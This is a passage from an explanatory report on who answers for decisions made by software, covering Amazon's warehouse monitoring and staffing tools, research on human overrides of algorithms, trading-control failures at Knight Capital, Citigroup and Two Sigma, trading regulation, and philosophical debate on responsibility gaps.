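Human resources staff could cancel warnings too. A former manager in Amazon's warehouses between 2020 and 2022 said they routinely exempted workers from write-ups, according to Fortune (2022). Amazon was struggling to hire enough workers at the time. If that was the reason, the exemptions protected workers without anyone judging whether a particular warning was fair, and they could stop once applicants became plentiful.

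Sometimes staff had to reverse the software's output in bulk. During the pandemic Amazon offered flexible personal leave, but the system handling it jammed and sent workers a "blizzard of job-abandonment notices", according to a New York Times investigation that the NZ Herald republished. Employees scrambled to save the jobs of people who had done nothing wrong, but the investigation found that Amazon's systems still caused inadvertent firings. Caseworkers who can reverse any single notice may be unable to correct them all when thousands arrive together.

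### The French fine and the appeal

French regulators looked at an earlier stage, the measurements. After press reports and employee complaints, the data protection authority CNIL inspected Amazon's French logistics company in November 2019 and fined it €32 million on 27 December 2023. CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) describes three indicators that CNIL considered illegal. "Stow Machine Gun" flagged an error when a worker shelving items scanned two of them less than 1.25 seconds apart, because haste makes mistakes more likely. "Idle time" flagged scanner inactivity of ten minutes or more, and "Latency under ten minutes" flagged gaps of one to ten minutes.

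CNIL accepted that Amazon's business could justify a scanner system but objected to measuring interruptions so precisely that employees might have to justify every one. This reverses the relationship Bovens described, because the worker becomes the actor who owes an explanation to the company, the forum that judges it.

CNIL also objected to Amazon keeping every worker's detailed data and statistics for 31 days. Amazon used this information to coach workers, move them between tasks, plan work and assess employees each week. CNIL thought real-time data and weekly totals would be enough. It also found that until April 2020 Amazon had not made sure temporary workers received its privacy policy before it collected their data. It found faults in the company's video surveillance as well.

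Amazon appealed in March 2024. On 23 December 2025 the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, cut the fine to €15 million. According to ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026), a digest of rulings by European courts, it ruled that all three indicators were lawful because they did not go beyond what Amazon's legitimate interests required or intrude excessively on workers' privacy and working conditions.

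The court also described the indicators more narrowly than CNIL had. According to PPC Land's account of the ruling, the 1.25-second signal was meant to find storage errors and did not require anyone to work at a particular speed. CNIL thought the latency indicator covered any gap of one to ten minutes, but the court found that it covered only the time just before and after scheduled breaks. If the court was right about that, the monitoring was much less intrusive than CNIL believed.

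The court ruled against Amazon on the 31-day retention period because the company had not shown why it needed to keep each indicator for that long. It described the breach as "serious negligence". Amazon had not contested the findings about temporary workers and video surveillance.

Deleting data sooner protects workers' privacy but can make a warning harder to contest. A worker warned for a slow Tuesday may need that day's scans to show that the conveyor stopped at eleven, which a weekly total would not show. A company could keep detailed records only for the incidents that led to a warning.

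### Quotas that nobody had written down

California's Warehouse Quotas law, passed in 2021 as Assembly Bill 701 and in effect since 2022, requires employers to give workers written notice of any quota, including the number of tasks per hour and the possible discipline for missing it. The required speed must not be dangerous or prevent workers from using the bathroom or taking meal and rest breaks, according to KQED's *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules*. New York, Oregon and Washington are among the states that have since adopted similar laws.

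In May 2024 California's Labor Commissioner cited Amazon for quota violations at two warehouses east of Los Angeles. 404 Media reported 46,697 violations in Moreno Valley and 12,320 in Redlands, at $100 each, totaling $5,901,700. The violations affected nearly 3,000 workers between October 2023 and March 2024, so the penalty came to about $2,000 per worker. According to SupplyChainBrain's *Amazon Fined Nearly $6M over Warehouse Quotas in California*, one worker said her employer had written her up for missing the target by one point when she did not know what the target was.

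Amazon said it had no quotas to disclose, writing in a statement published by Fortune (2024) that "we don't have fixed quotas." It said it evaluated individual performance over a long period and in relation to how the rest of the site was doing, and that workers who had trouble finding the information could talk to a manager. The Labor Commissioner's office replied that a required pace counts as a quota under the law if workers face discipline for missing it. Commissioner Lilia García-Brower called Amazon's peer-to-peer evaluation "exactly the kind of system" the law was meant to prevent, according to Insurance Journal (2024).

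A relative standard can be harder on workers than a fixed one. Suppose a warehouse warns the slowest five of its 100 pickers each week. A picker who handles 80 items an hour is safe as long as at least five colleagues are slower. If those colleagues overtake her, she gets a warning for working exactly as she did before, and no manager could have told her at the start of the week what pace she would need. Comparing workers with one another does protect them on days when the conveyors keep stopping and a fixed quota would punish everyone, but a company could get the same benefit by lowering a published quota on those days.

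Amazon appealed, and in 2024 the case was still waiting for a hearing. No outcome appears to have become public since. The state's overall enforcement also looks modest. The Los Angeles Times (2024), citing the Warehouse Worker Resource Center, reported that the commissioner's office imposed $7.8 million in penalties from September 2023 to June 2024 on employers for failing to give workers written quotas. About three-quarters of that came from the two Amazon citations.

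A written quota lets a worker check whether she missed it, much as the courier in the depot could check a fixed lateness rule. It helps less when she missed the quota for a good reason, because a supervisor still has to decide whether to accept the reason.

### Managers who ignored the staffing plan

In July 2026 Business Insider reported on a dispute over who decides where Amazon's warehouse staff work. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026) summarizes that report in Chinese and describes internal documents and Slack messages about several tools, including Full Facility Load Balancing and DOPLERS, which calculates staffing plans. Some warehouse managers had ignored the recommendations, asked engineers to switch off automated functions, or found other ways around the system.

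Managers said the software missed what was happening on the floor and overreacted to brief slowdowns, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (2026). That is a plausible weakness in a system that recalculates every three minutes. If a truck arrives ten minutes late, the software might send idle packers to another area just before the parcels reach them, while a manager who has spoken to the driver would know to wait.

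The documents also describe less defensible conduct. Some managers wanted to keep extra people in their own area, and some sites were overstaffed or edited time records to conceal working hours. A manager whose area falls behind has to explain it, but the harm from keeping extra people usually falls on another area, so keeping them can make sense for the manager even when it is wasteful for the warehouse.

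Amazon concluded in one document that good recommendations were not enough, because manual changes and old habits would undermine even the best model unless the system enforced its decisions. In another planning document, it made enforcement the goal for 2026. Amazon told Business Insider that the central premise of its report was wrong. Amazon said it was testing the technology in a few US warehouses, that managers still made the final staffing decisions, and that the report relied partly on an early planning document about isolated problems.

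Amazon's statement describes who decides now, and the documents describe a plan for later, so the two don't necessarily conflict. Enforcing the system's recommendations would also change who is accountable for the result. Amazon can reasonably ask managers why an area was short of people while they can still refuse a recommendation, but once they can't, whoever set the system's rules has to answer that question.

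Another of the documents argues that Amazon cannot measure the software's accuracy without enforcing its recommendations. If the software recommends moving five people and the manager moves nobody, Amazon never learns whether the area would have coped without those five. But if Amazon always enforced the recommendations, it would never learn what the manager would have achieved. Enforcing them only on randomly chosen occasions would let Amazon measure both.

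### What experiments have found

Researchers have run similar experiments at other companies, including one at the Chinese company Alibaba, the setting closest to Amazon's warehouses. Alibaba's software told packers which items to put in which box and in what order. In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that packers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages. About three-quarters of the switches were to a larger box, and they increased packing time by around 50%, according to a summary by Imdahl, who studies human changes to algorithmic recommendations.

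Packers sometimes departed from the instructions because they had information the software lacked and had a better solution. For example, an item might have been bulkier than its listed dimensions, so the recommended box would not close. At other times they were avoiding a complicated instruction. Fitting eight items into a small box with no room to spare may be efficient in theory but slow and annoying, and using a bigger box is easier.

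Sun and colleagues designed an algorithm to account for the switches rather than forbidding them, and randomly assigned orders to it or to Alibaba's original algorithm. Among packages for which a switch was likely, the share that packers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. (One published abstract gives 30.1% and 24.5% for departures from the instructions.) These shares are much higher than 5.8% because they exclude packages unlikely to be switched. Alibaba got this modest improvement by treating the packers' overrides as information about its own instructions.

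Managers also assigned work better than software in a randomized experiment. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports on Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where analysts process cases against companies. Managers chose the lists of cases for some analysts, and an algorithm chose them for others. The share of cases that analysts completed on time was 5 percentage points lower when the algorithm chose. Separately, the researchers gave some cases a suggested completion date, which raised timely completion by about 4 percentage points. This was an office rather than a warehouse, but the software was likewise deciding who does what. The algorithm's lists lost the benefit of managers' discretion in matching cases to analysts, while the suggested dates left that discretion intact.

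Studies of retailers provide more evidence, much of it on stock and prices. Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha ran a field experiment, published in 2020, at a car parts retailer whose merchants could override software that decided what to stock. The overrides reduced profit overall but helped with products whose sales were still growing, for which past data are a poor guide. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, which uses data from a large retailer, describes a similar pattern in forecasting. Managers improved forecasts by overriding the model selectively when there was little historical data or conditions were uncertain, but made forecasts worse when they were under pressure from others or had the wrong incentives. Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, tested forecasts for about 1,888 retail products and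 likewise treated uncertainty as a critical factor, along with how far ahead the forecast was made.

*The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, a 2022 study, shows clear habits among store managers who could change the software's orders. They put off ordering when the software recommended it, rushed to order when it did not, and tended to order too much. A manager may have a good reason to delay one order, such as a full stockroom, but it is hard to think of local knowledge that would justify all three habits. Over-ordering looks more like Amazon's managers keeping extra staff, since customers complain about an empty shelf and rarely notice a full stockroom.

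A pricing experiment by Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues tested what happens when a company blocks overrides. It covered 32,000 products in 12 countries, where employees could propose prices to replace the software's. The researchers blocked some of these proposals, and the affected products did better on average. For commercial reasons, though, they experimented only on proposals that an algorithm had predicted would do worse than others. The result supports screening out the least promising overrides, but it does not show that the company should have blocked all of them.

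Less is known about what happens when delivery drivers override the software. A driver may leave the planned route because a loading bay closes at noon, a customer is never home before four, or the only legal parking space is on the other side of the road. The driver may also put off a block of flats without a lift until the end of the day. In 2021 Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology held a competition to predict the order in which experienced drivers would make their stops. The competition used the drivers' own sequences as the standard, which suggests that Amazon thought they contained knowledge worth copying, but it did not measure whether leaving the planned route saved time.

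Together, these studies support overrides by people who have a specific fact that the software lacks, such as a late truck or an item that won't fit. They count against overrides that follow the same pattern whatever the circumstances, or that make one person's job easier but leave someone else worse off. Both kinds look identical in a log that records only that a person changed the decision. Asking for a reason helps a little, but people can easily enter a vague one such as "local conditions".

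### How to read an override rate

How often staff override software is not a reliable measure of how well they oversee it, though companies may cite it as evidence of oversight. A rate near zero doesn't necessarily mean that staff approve decisions without checking them, and a high rate doesn't necessarily mean that they are vigilant or stubborn. In the hypothetical depots below, software makes 1,000 decisions a week, and a supervisor can change any of them. Every override either corrects a wrong decision or spoils a right one.

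| Depot | Wrong decisions by the software | Overrides | Wrong decisions fixed | Right decisions spoiled | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10 | 10 (1%) | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| South | 100 | 10 (1%) | 9 | 1 | 92 |
| East | 200 | 200 (20%) | 180 | 20 | 40 |
| West | 20 | 200 (20%) | 10 | 190 | 200 |

North and South have the same override rate, and their supervisors are equally accurate when they step in. North's supervisor has little to correct, while South's misses 91 mistakes. East's software is poor, perhaps because a road closure has made its map useless, but the supervisor corrects most of its mistakes that week. West's software is fairly good, but the supervisor's overrides make the results ten times worse. The override rates alone do not distinguish North from South or East from West.

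Blocking a random half of the overrides would show that most overrides at West replace a right decision with a wrong one. About 95 of the 100 overrides that went through there would leave a wrong decision, compared with about five of the 100 that the depot blocked. At East, the figures would be about 10 and 90. A depot could run this test on routes or box sizes, but it should not block overrides that a supervisor makes for safety or that cancel an unfair warning.

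That experiment would not reveal South's problem, which lies in decisions that nobody changed, so somebody also has to check a sample of those. Among 100 decisions that the supervisor left alone, a careful checker would expect to find about nine mistakes at South and probably none at North. The checker also needs to judge how serious each mistake is, because the table counts a wasted minute and a dangerous workload as one wrong decision each.

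The override rate becomes even less informative when a company sets a target for it. Amazon reportedly planned to reduce manual staffing interventions. At Alibaba, packers switched boxes less often because the instructions had improved. Amazon's number could fall for the same reason, but it could also fall because managers had stopped questioning the software's decisions or because the company no longer let them refuse.

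## How do trading firms answer for decisions no person has time to review?

A warehouse manager can, for now, refuse a staffing plan they distrust, but nobody at a trading firm can refuse individual orders, because the software may send more than a thousand a second. People can only set limits before trading starts and stop the system when something goes wrong. Financial regulators have detailed rules on both. When a firm fails badly, they also publish an account of what happened, with far more detail than outsiders have about the software at Uber or Amazon.

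### From a model to an exchange

Suppose a trading firm's model estimates that a share selling for $20.00 is worth $20.05, and its software decides to buy 10,000 shares. Buying them all at once might push the price up, so an execution algorithm splits this "parent order" into 100 "child orders" of 100 shares each and spreads them over several minutes. A router picks an exchange for each child order, and the exchange matches it with someone else's offer to sell.

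People at a trading firm choose the trading model, its settings and how much money it can risk, but nobody reviews the orders it places. Instead, programs called pre-trade controls check each order against fixed limits, such as a maximum value of $1 million, and reject any order that exceeds them.

A kill switch cancels orders that have not yet traded, but it does not undo completed trades, because each one involves another party. A firm that stops its system after a bad minute still owns everything it bought in that minute and has to sell it at whatever price the market offers. The best hope for the courier with no shifts was to have the decision reversed, but a trading firm can rarely count on that for its trades.

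### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital Americas, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares in 2011 and 2012, traded 397 million shares by mistake on 1 August 2012 through its order router. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the error to 2003, when Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Power Peg filled a large "parent" order by sending smaller "child" orders, and a counter was supposed to stop it once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would send orders endlessly if anyone switched it on.

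In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that was due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on each order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one, where the flag still activated Power Peg. Nobody noticed, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work.

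From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. In the 45 minutes after the market opened at 9:30, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second.

Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up when the market opened, but they could not quickly tell where it came from because the account held leftover positions from several sources. No automatic control enforced the account's $2 million limit. Knight's main monitoring screen did not display the limits or send alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

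Technicians looked for the fault while the router went on trading. At one point they removed the new code, an obvious possible cause on the morning of its release, from the seven servers that had it. Those servers had been working correctly, but without the new code they ran Power Peg too, and the number of orders grew. Knight had given its staff no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

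By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold short about $3.15 billion in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, and its parent company merged with a rival within a year. Knight paid $12 million to settle SEC charges without admitting or denying the findings. The case was the first the SEC had brought under its market access rule (SEC, 2013).

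Missing the server was an ordinary mistake, and the SEC concentrated on why nothing stopped the orders that followed. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, which would have exposed the fault whatever its cause. It also had no firm-wide limit that automatically blocked new orders, although one of its trading groups had an automatic shutdown for some strategies. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used leftover test data in the live market. It fixed that problem without checking whether other systems could also send bad orders.

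### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Ten years later, Citigroup's London trading business had many of the limits that Knight lacked, but not the one it needed most. On the morning of 2 May 2022, a British bank holiday, a trader trying to sell a $58 million basket of European shares typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. That created an order for 58 million units of a share index, each worth about $7,684, or $444 billion in total.

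*Final Notice* (2024), by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, explains why the trader did not notice the error. The trader checked the total in one field, which should have multiplied the quantity by the index price. The price feed was down, so the software used minus one as the price, and the field showed minus 58,000,000, which looked like the expected figure. Other fields showed the true total.

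The basket contained orders for 349 stocks. Their fate shows which controls worked (values are rounded).

| What happened | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limits blocked them when the trader entered the basket | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected them because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Other controls suspended them after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
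| They stayed open until the trader cancelled the basket | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup's hard limits blocked any order above $2 billion or 200 million shares in a single stock. They stopped more than half of the basket by value, even though the trader believed the order was correct. But the error was spread over so many stocks that the average order was about $1.3 billion, well under the limit. A hard limit on the whole basket would have cancelled everything. The New York desk had used one since 2013, but the company had never extended it to London.

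The software also showed a pop-up with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Most came from soft limits, which a trader can override. The trader could cancel the whole basket or override every soft warning with one click, and overrode them without reading the full list. One soft limit applied to the basket's total value, but because of the missing data, its warning showed only that the software could not find that value. A final confirmation box showed about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

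The damage would have been much worse if the software had sold everything at once. The trader had selected an algorithm that spreads sales over the day to get close to the average price, so it sold only $1.4 billion in the 14 minutes before the trader cancelled the basket. Another control suspended trading in a stock if the price moved too far from its level when the order arrived. It would have suspended more orders at its earlier threshold of 5%, but staff had raised the threshold to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody had reviewed it since.

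The people monitoring the system did not help. The team that normally monitored these orders was on leave and had handed over to another desk six minutes before the error. That desk received 284 alerts about large orders within six seconds and did not escalate them. When share prices fell across Europe, its staff called other trading desks and checked newswires to find out why. A second monitoring team, whose system had filtered out most of the alerts, emailed the desk 20 minutes after the basket was gone. The trader found the error alone after noticing an unexpected position on a separate risk screen at 09:07, and needed several attempts to cancel.

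Citigroup lost $48 million, and the FCA fined it £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks, fined it another £33.9 million. This was the PRA's first penalty under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) says that the regulator had repeatedly warned Citigroup about poor trading controls since 2018. Citigroup had also tested its systems separately, without following a trade from one to the next.

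Within 11 days of the error, Citigroup had added a basket limit of $4 billion in London and cut the limit for a single stock to $250 million. It could presumably have done so years earlier. Hard limits are good at preventing catastrophes, but they miss many smaller mistakes because they have to leave room for the largest legitimate trade. The new basket limit, for example, would still allow a sale almost 70 times as large as the one the trader intended.

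### Unauthorized changes at Two Sigma

Two Sigma, a New York investment firm that relies on statistical models, had faults in the models themselves, so its orders could have looked normal. In January 2025, the firm settled charges by the SEC. According to the SEC's announcement, published by Newsfile as *SEC Charges Two Sigma for Failing to Address Known Vulnerabilities*, employees had recognized weaknesses in some of the models by March 2019, but the firm did not address them until August 2023. It also failed to supervise an employee whose unauthorized changes to more than a dozen models altered its investment decisions.

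Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, which also covered a separate breach of whistleblower rules. It fired the employee in 2024, and prosecutors later charged him with fraud and money laundering. Foley & Lardner's *Parallel SEC Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025) describes a further allegation that, after the firm found out, he changed the models' settings again to hide what he had done.

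A maximum order size does not protect against a tampered model, which can lose money through thousands of normal-looking trades. The firm needed an earlier control that prevented anyone from changing a live model without another person's approval. It also needed a record of changes that the person making them could not edit.

### What the rules require

The US Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) dates from November 2010 and covers brokers with direct access to an exchange. As the SEC explained in the Knight case, a broker must have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits, orders with the wrong price or size, and apparent duplicates. It must keep a written description of these controls for regulators. It must also review at least once a year whether the controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

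The EU has a longer list of requirements, RTS 6, which took effect in 2018. Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU. The most recent guidance is the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators. The briefing is not binding, but it describes what those regulators should look for.

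Trading counts as algorithmic if software decides any part of an order, such as its price, size or timing, beyond choosing where to send it. A firm can't avoid the rules by having a trader approve each order. In this respect RTS 6 is stricter than Article 22 of the GDPR, under which Uber could argue that a decision wasn't covered because its staff in Kraków had reviewed it.

Before using an algorithm, a firm must test it, including under stressed market conditions, and it must test the algorithm again after any material change. ESMA warns that small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested, and it counts retraining a machine learning model as a reason to consider new tests. The firm's systems must also be able to handle twice their highest volume of the previous six months.

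During trading, hard limits must block orders that are too large or too far from the market price. They must also cap the number of messages a firm sends and how often a strategy can repeat. Traders must not be able to override a hard limit or avoid it by splitting an order. ESMA expects firms to check the parent order, each child order and the running total of child orders. A check on the running total would have caught Knight's fault, because a child order can look normal even when the parent order has already been filled.

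Soft limits are optional, but ESMA strongly recommends them. It suggests requiring traders to do more than click to dismiss one, for example by entering the order again. Re-entering the order might not have prevented Citigroup's error, since the trader could have typed 58 million into the same wrong box. Asking the trader for the basket's total value in dollars would have been a better test.

Both the trader and an independent risk team must monitor trading as it happens. ESMA does not consider the head of the trading desk independent, or think IT staff have enough power to challenge a trader. The firm must also be able to cancel any or all of its open orders with a kill switch, and to identify the algorithm and the trader or client behind each one. Exchanges have their own controls. *Surveilling for disorderly trading* (2018), a blog post on the EU rules, lists limits on orders per second,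 measures to manage volatility, the power to suspend a member and a kill switch.

Firms must record and approve every material change to an algorithm. High-frequency traders must also keep time-stamped records of all their orders, including cancelled ones, and give them to regulators on request. A firm's risk managers must assess its compliance with RTS 6 once a year, and senior management must approve the result. A firm that buys its algorithm from a supplier is still fully responsible for it. ESMA says the contract should let the firm suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent.

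### Putting a name to a control

In March 2012, less than five months before the failure, Knight's chief executive signed the annual certification that the Market Access Rule required. It said only that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls complied. The SEC found that this was a drafting error that the chief executive had not noticed. Eight senior employees had signed a report with a similar error, and all of them believed that Knight was following the rule. Knight had never considered in its reviews whether the router might malfunction, so even a correctly worded certificate would have provided little assurance.

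Britain goes further in attaching duties to individuals. Its Senior Managers Regime, which has covered banks since 2016 and most other financial firms since 2019, requires each senior manager to have a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalize the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined a former chief information officer of the bank TSB £81,620 over a failed computer migration. The regime resembles Thompson's proposal to name in advance the people who answer for an organization's design.

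Regulators do not always use that power. Both Citigroup notices penalize only the company, a practice that Thompson objected to.

A statement of responsibilities also needs to match the firm's actual controls. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, but in some cases nobody had clearly defined who was responsible for them. Some firms' lists of algorithms did not say who could operate them. Some compliance staff knew too little about the technology to challenge the traders, and some self-assessments skipped parts of RTS 6. Firms that bought algorithms from suppliers relied on the suppliers' simulation tests.

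Other firms did considerably better. Some required a senior manager to approve every change to an algorithm, however small, and some tried out new algorithms with small trades that staff watched closely. The FCA gave all ten firms individual feedback but required formal assurances of progress, called attestations, from only two, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

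### Model risk guidance and AI agents

Banks also use models to approve loans, detect fraud and measure risk, and the rules for exchanges do not cover those decisions. For 15 years, US banks followed guidance from 2011 on managing the risk that a model is wrong or misused. The guidance recommended that people who had not built a model should test its assumptions and compare its predictions with actual results.

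In April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, joined the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation in replacing that guidance. The new version still covers testing, validation and monitoring, but it excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticize a bank for failing to follow it.

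The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks must still manage agents under the general expectations for risk and governance. By June, regulators had begun asking banks about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). A separate framework from the OCC (2026) helps examiners assess what the agency calls "Super Intelligence", including agents, in activities such as lending, payments and trading. It covers permitted uses, human control, testing, record-keeping and independent challenge.

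Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general want Congress to address AI agents, whereas the agencies left them out of their guidance. In October, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that banking regulators were increasing their efforts to contain the risks of AI.

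The gap probably matters less for trading than for lending, because a bank cannot use anything like a maximum order size to detect that an agent has refused a loan for a bad reason. An order that an agent sends through a broker faces the same price and size limits as any other, because those limits do not depend on how the decision was made. European regulators rely on the same principle. RTS 6 does not mention AI, and the EU's AI Act does not currently classify algorithmic trading as high-risk. But ESMA expects firms to consider AI-generated trading signals when they set their limits, and to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions.

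### Why trading is easier to police than a roster

An order has a price, a size and a time, so a firm can specify in advance which orders are unacceptable. The depot could do this for some harms, such as a sudden loss of hours, but not for most questions of fairness. Trading firms also answer to a regulator that can demand their records, fine them and take away their permission to trade. The regulator will not let a firm shift the blame to its software supplier, whereas a German courier may find that neither the subcontractor nor the platform will answer for a decision.

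Trading firms also have a financial reason to prevent errors. Knight's trading loss was about 38 times its penalty, whereas a depot may lose nothing when it gives a courier a week without work. Two Sigma's case suggests how much it matters whether a firm bears the losses itself, because much of the harm fell on clients' money and the firm left known weaknesses in place for more than four years. But self-interest alone is not enough, since Knight had not linked its limits to its router even though its own money was at risk.

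These cases don't show how often the controls work, because regulators publish orders or notices about disasters, while the errors that hard limits block usually aren't made public. ESMA expects firms to count how often their limits are triggered, and those figures would give a better idea of how many errors the limits prevent.

The rules also do little for other people in the market. Knight's orders moved the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10%, so some investors got worse prices. The $12 million penalty did not depend on finding those investors or working out their losses.

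### The 2010 flash crash

Each firm's internal limits can also fail when the harm comes from how several firms' algorithms react to one another. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell by nearly 1,000 points, to about 9% below the previous day's close, and recovered most of the loss within minutes. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures, explained the fall in a joint report that September. An investment company had used an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. The algorithm was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time.

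Trading volume, usually a good sign of how many buyers there are, was misleading that day. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, the algorithm would try to sell 900 in the next. If high-frequency traders then passed the same contracts quickly among themselves and volume rose to 40,000, it would try to sell 3,600, although no new long-term buyer had appeared. In one 14-second period, the report found, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. As prices fell, other firms' systems paused or withdrew, leaving even fewer buyers.

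The selling algorithm was following its instructions, and firms that stopped buying as the market fell were protecting themselves, as their own controls might require. The investment company could reasonably be held responsible for omitting a price limit, but it did not control how other firms responded. The exchange that traded the futures disputed the emphasis on that one seller. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large fake orders. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders, but researchers disagree about how much they affected the crash. Thompson's problem of many hands arises here across separate companies, which may not know they are affecting one another.

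Recovery began after the futures exchange's automatic controls paused trading for five seconds. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their earlier level, a rare large-scale reversal. US regulators then introduced pauses for individual stocks and, from 2013, price bands that block trades too far from recent prices. These hard limits apply to the whole market and can work before anyone knows which firm or combination of firms is causing the trouble.

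Finding out who was responsible for a market disruption can take months. The SEC and CFTC's joint report on the flash crash of May 2010 took nearly five months, partly because no single database contained every order. In 2012 the SEC told exchanges to build one, the Consolidated Audit Trail, but firms began reporting to it only in 2020.

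## Does a human sign-off keep a person responsible?

Trading firms don't ask anyone to approve individual orders, because the orders come too fast. Where software makes slower decisions, such as who gets a shift or whose account to close, companies often require a person to sign off first. This makes that person formally responsible for the decision. Whether they are responsible in more than a formal sense depends on what they knew when they approved it and whether they could have refused.

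### Matthias's responsibility gap

The best-known argument that nobody may be responsible comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. Matthias starts from two of the usual conditions for moral responsibility, knowledge and the freedom to act otherwise, and treats them together as control. The operator of an ordinary machine has this control because the manual describes what the machine will do. If the machine causes harm while working as described, the operator is responsible, but if it does something else, the manufacturer is.

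A machine that learns doesn't fit this division, because it keeps changing its own rules after delivery, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict a particular action. Its mistakes aren't necessarily defects, since it learns partly by trying things that turn out badly. Matthias adds that people often can't supervise such a machine, because it has information they lack, works too fast or would cost too much to watch. Society won't give these machines up, because simpler ones can't do the same work. He concludes that it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for a growing class of machine actions.

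One of his examples is a coordination decision. The lifts in an office tower learn when and where people need them, and one day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, which costs the company a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the software will eventually minimize the average wait, but the manufacturer could not have foreseen this half-hour wait.

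In many offices and depots, software saves work even if somebody checks the result. A manager might need a day to write a roster for 60 couriers but only half an hour to check one. Matthias's reason for dismissing sign-off therefore doesn't apply there. He argued in a footnote, about a program that looks for lung cancer cells in places without a senior pathologist, that if an expert could check every machine, nobody would need the machine. Sign-off may still not meet his conditions for responsibility, which include knowledge and control. If half an hour isn't enough to tell whether the roster is wrong, the manager signs without gaining either.

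### Is there really a gap?

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, doubts that unpredictability excuses as much as Matthias thought. He imagines an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle that she can neither control nor predict, without trying to reduce the risks. If the vehicle injures bystanders, she is plainly to blame, because she was careless. A responsibility gap can therefore arise only when everyone took proper care and nobody meant any harm. But people who take proper care with an ordinary machine usually aren't to blame for accidents either. Königs says that believers in the gap have not specified what conduct becomes blameless only because the machine is autonomous. He also argues that such gaps, if they exist, are not very worrying.

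His argument works well for organizations, which make the same kind of decision thousands of times. Matthias thought that knowing 97% of lifts run close to their best was no help, because it guarantees nothing about a particular lift. But a company that expects 2% of its rosters to be wrong can decide whether 2% is acceptable and how it will compensate the people affected. Whoever made that decision, or should have made it, can answer for it. Thompson similarly said that executives should foresee the kinds of mistake their organizations are likely to make.

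Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the debate has treated several problems as one. Matthias described a gap in culpability, where harm occurs and nobody deserves blame. A gap in moral accountability can arise when people can't explain their own decisions to one another. For example, a doctor who relies on diagnostic software may be unable to tell a patient how it reached its result. A gap in public accountability leaves citizens without an explanation from a government agency, perhaps because a private contractor wrote the software and won't disclose how it works. A gap in what they call active responsibility can arise when the people who design or use a system don't realize that preventing harm is part of their job, or lack the skill or motivation to do it. Bureaucracy and commercial secrecy can cause all four gaps without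 any machine learning.

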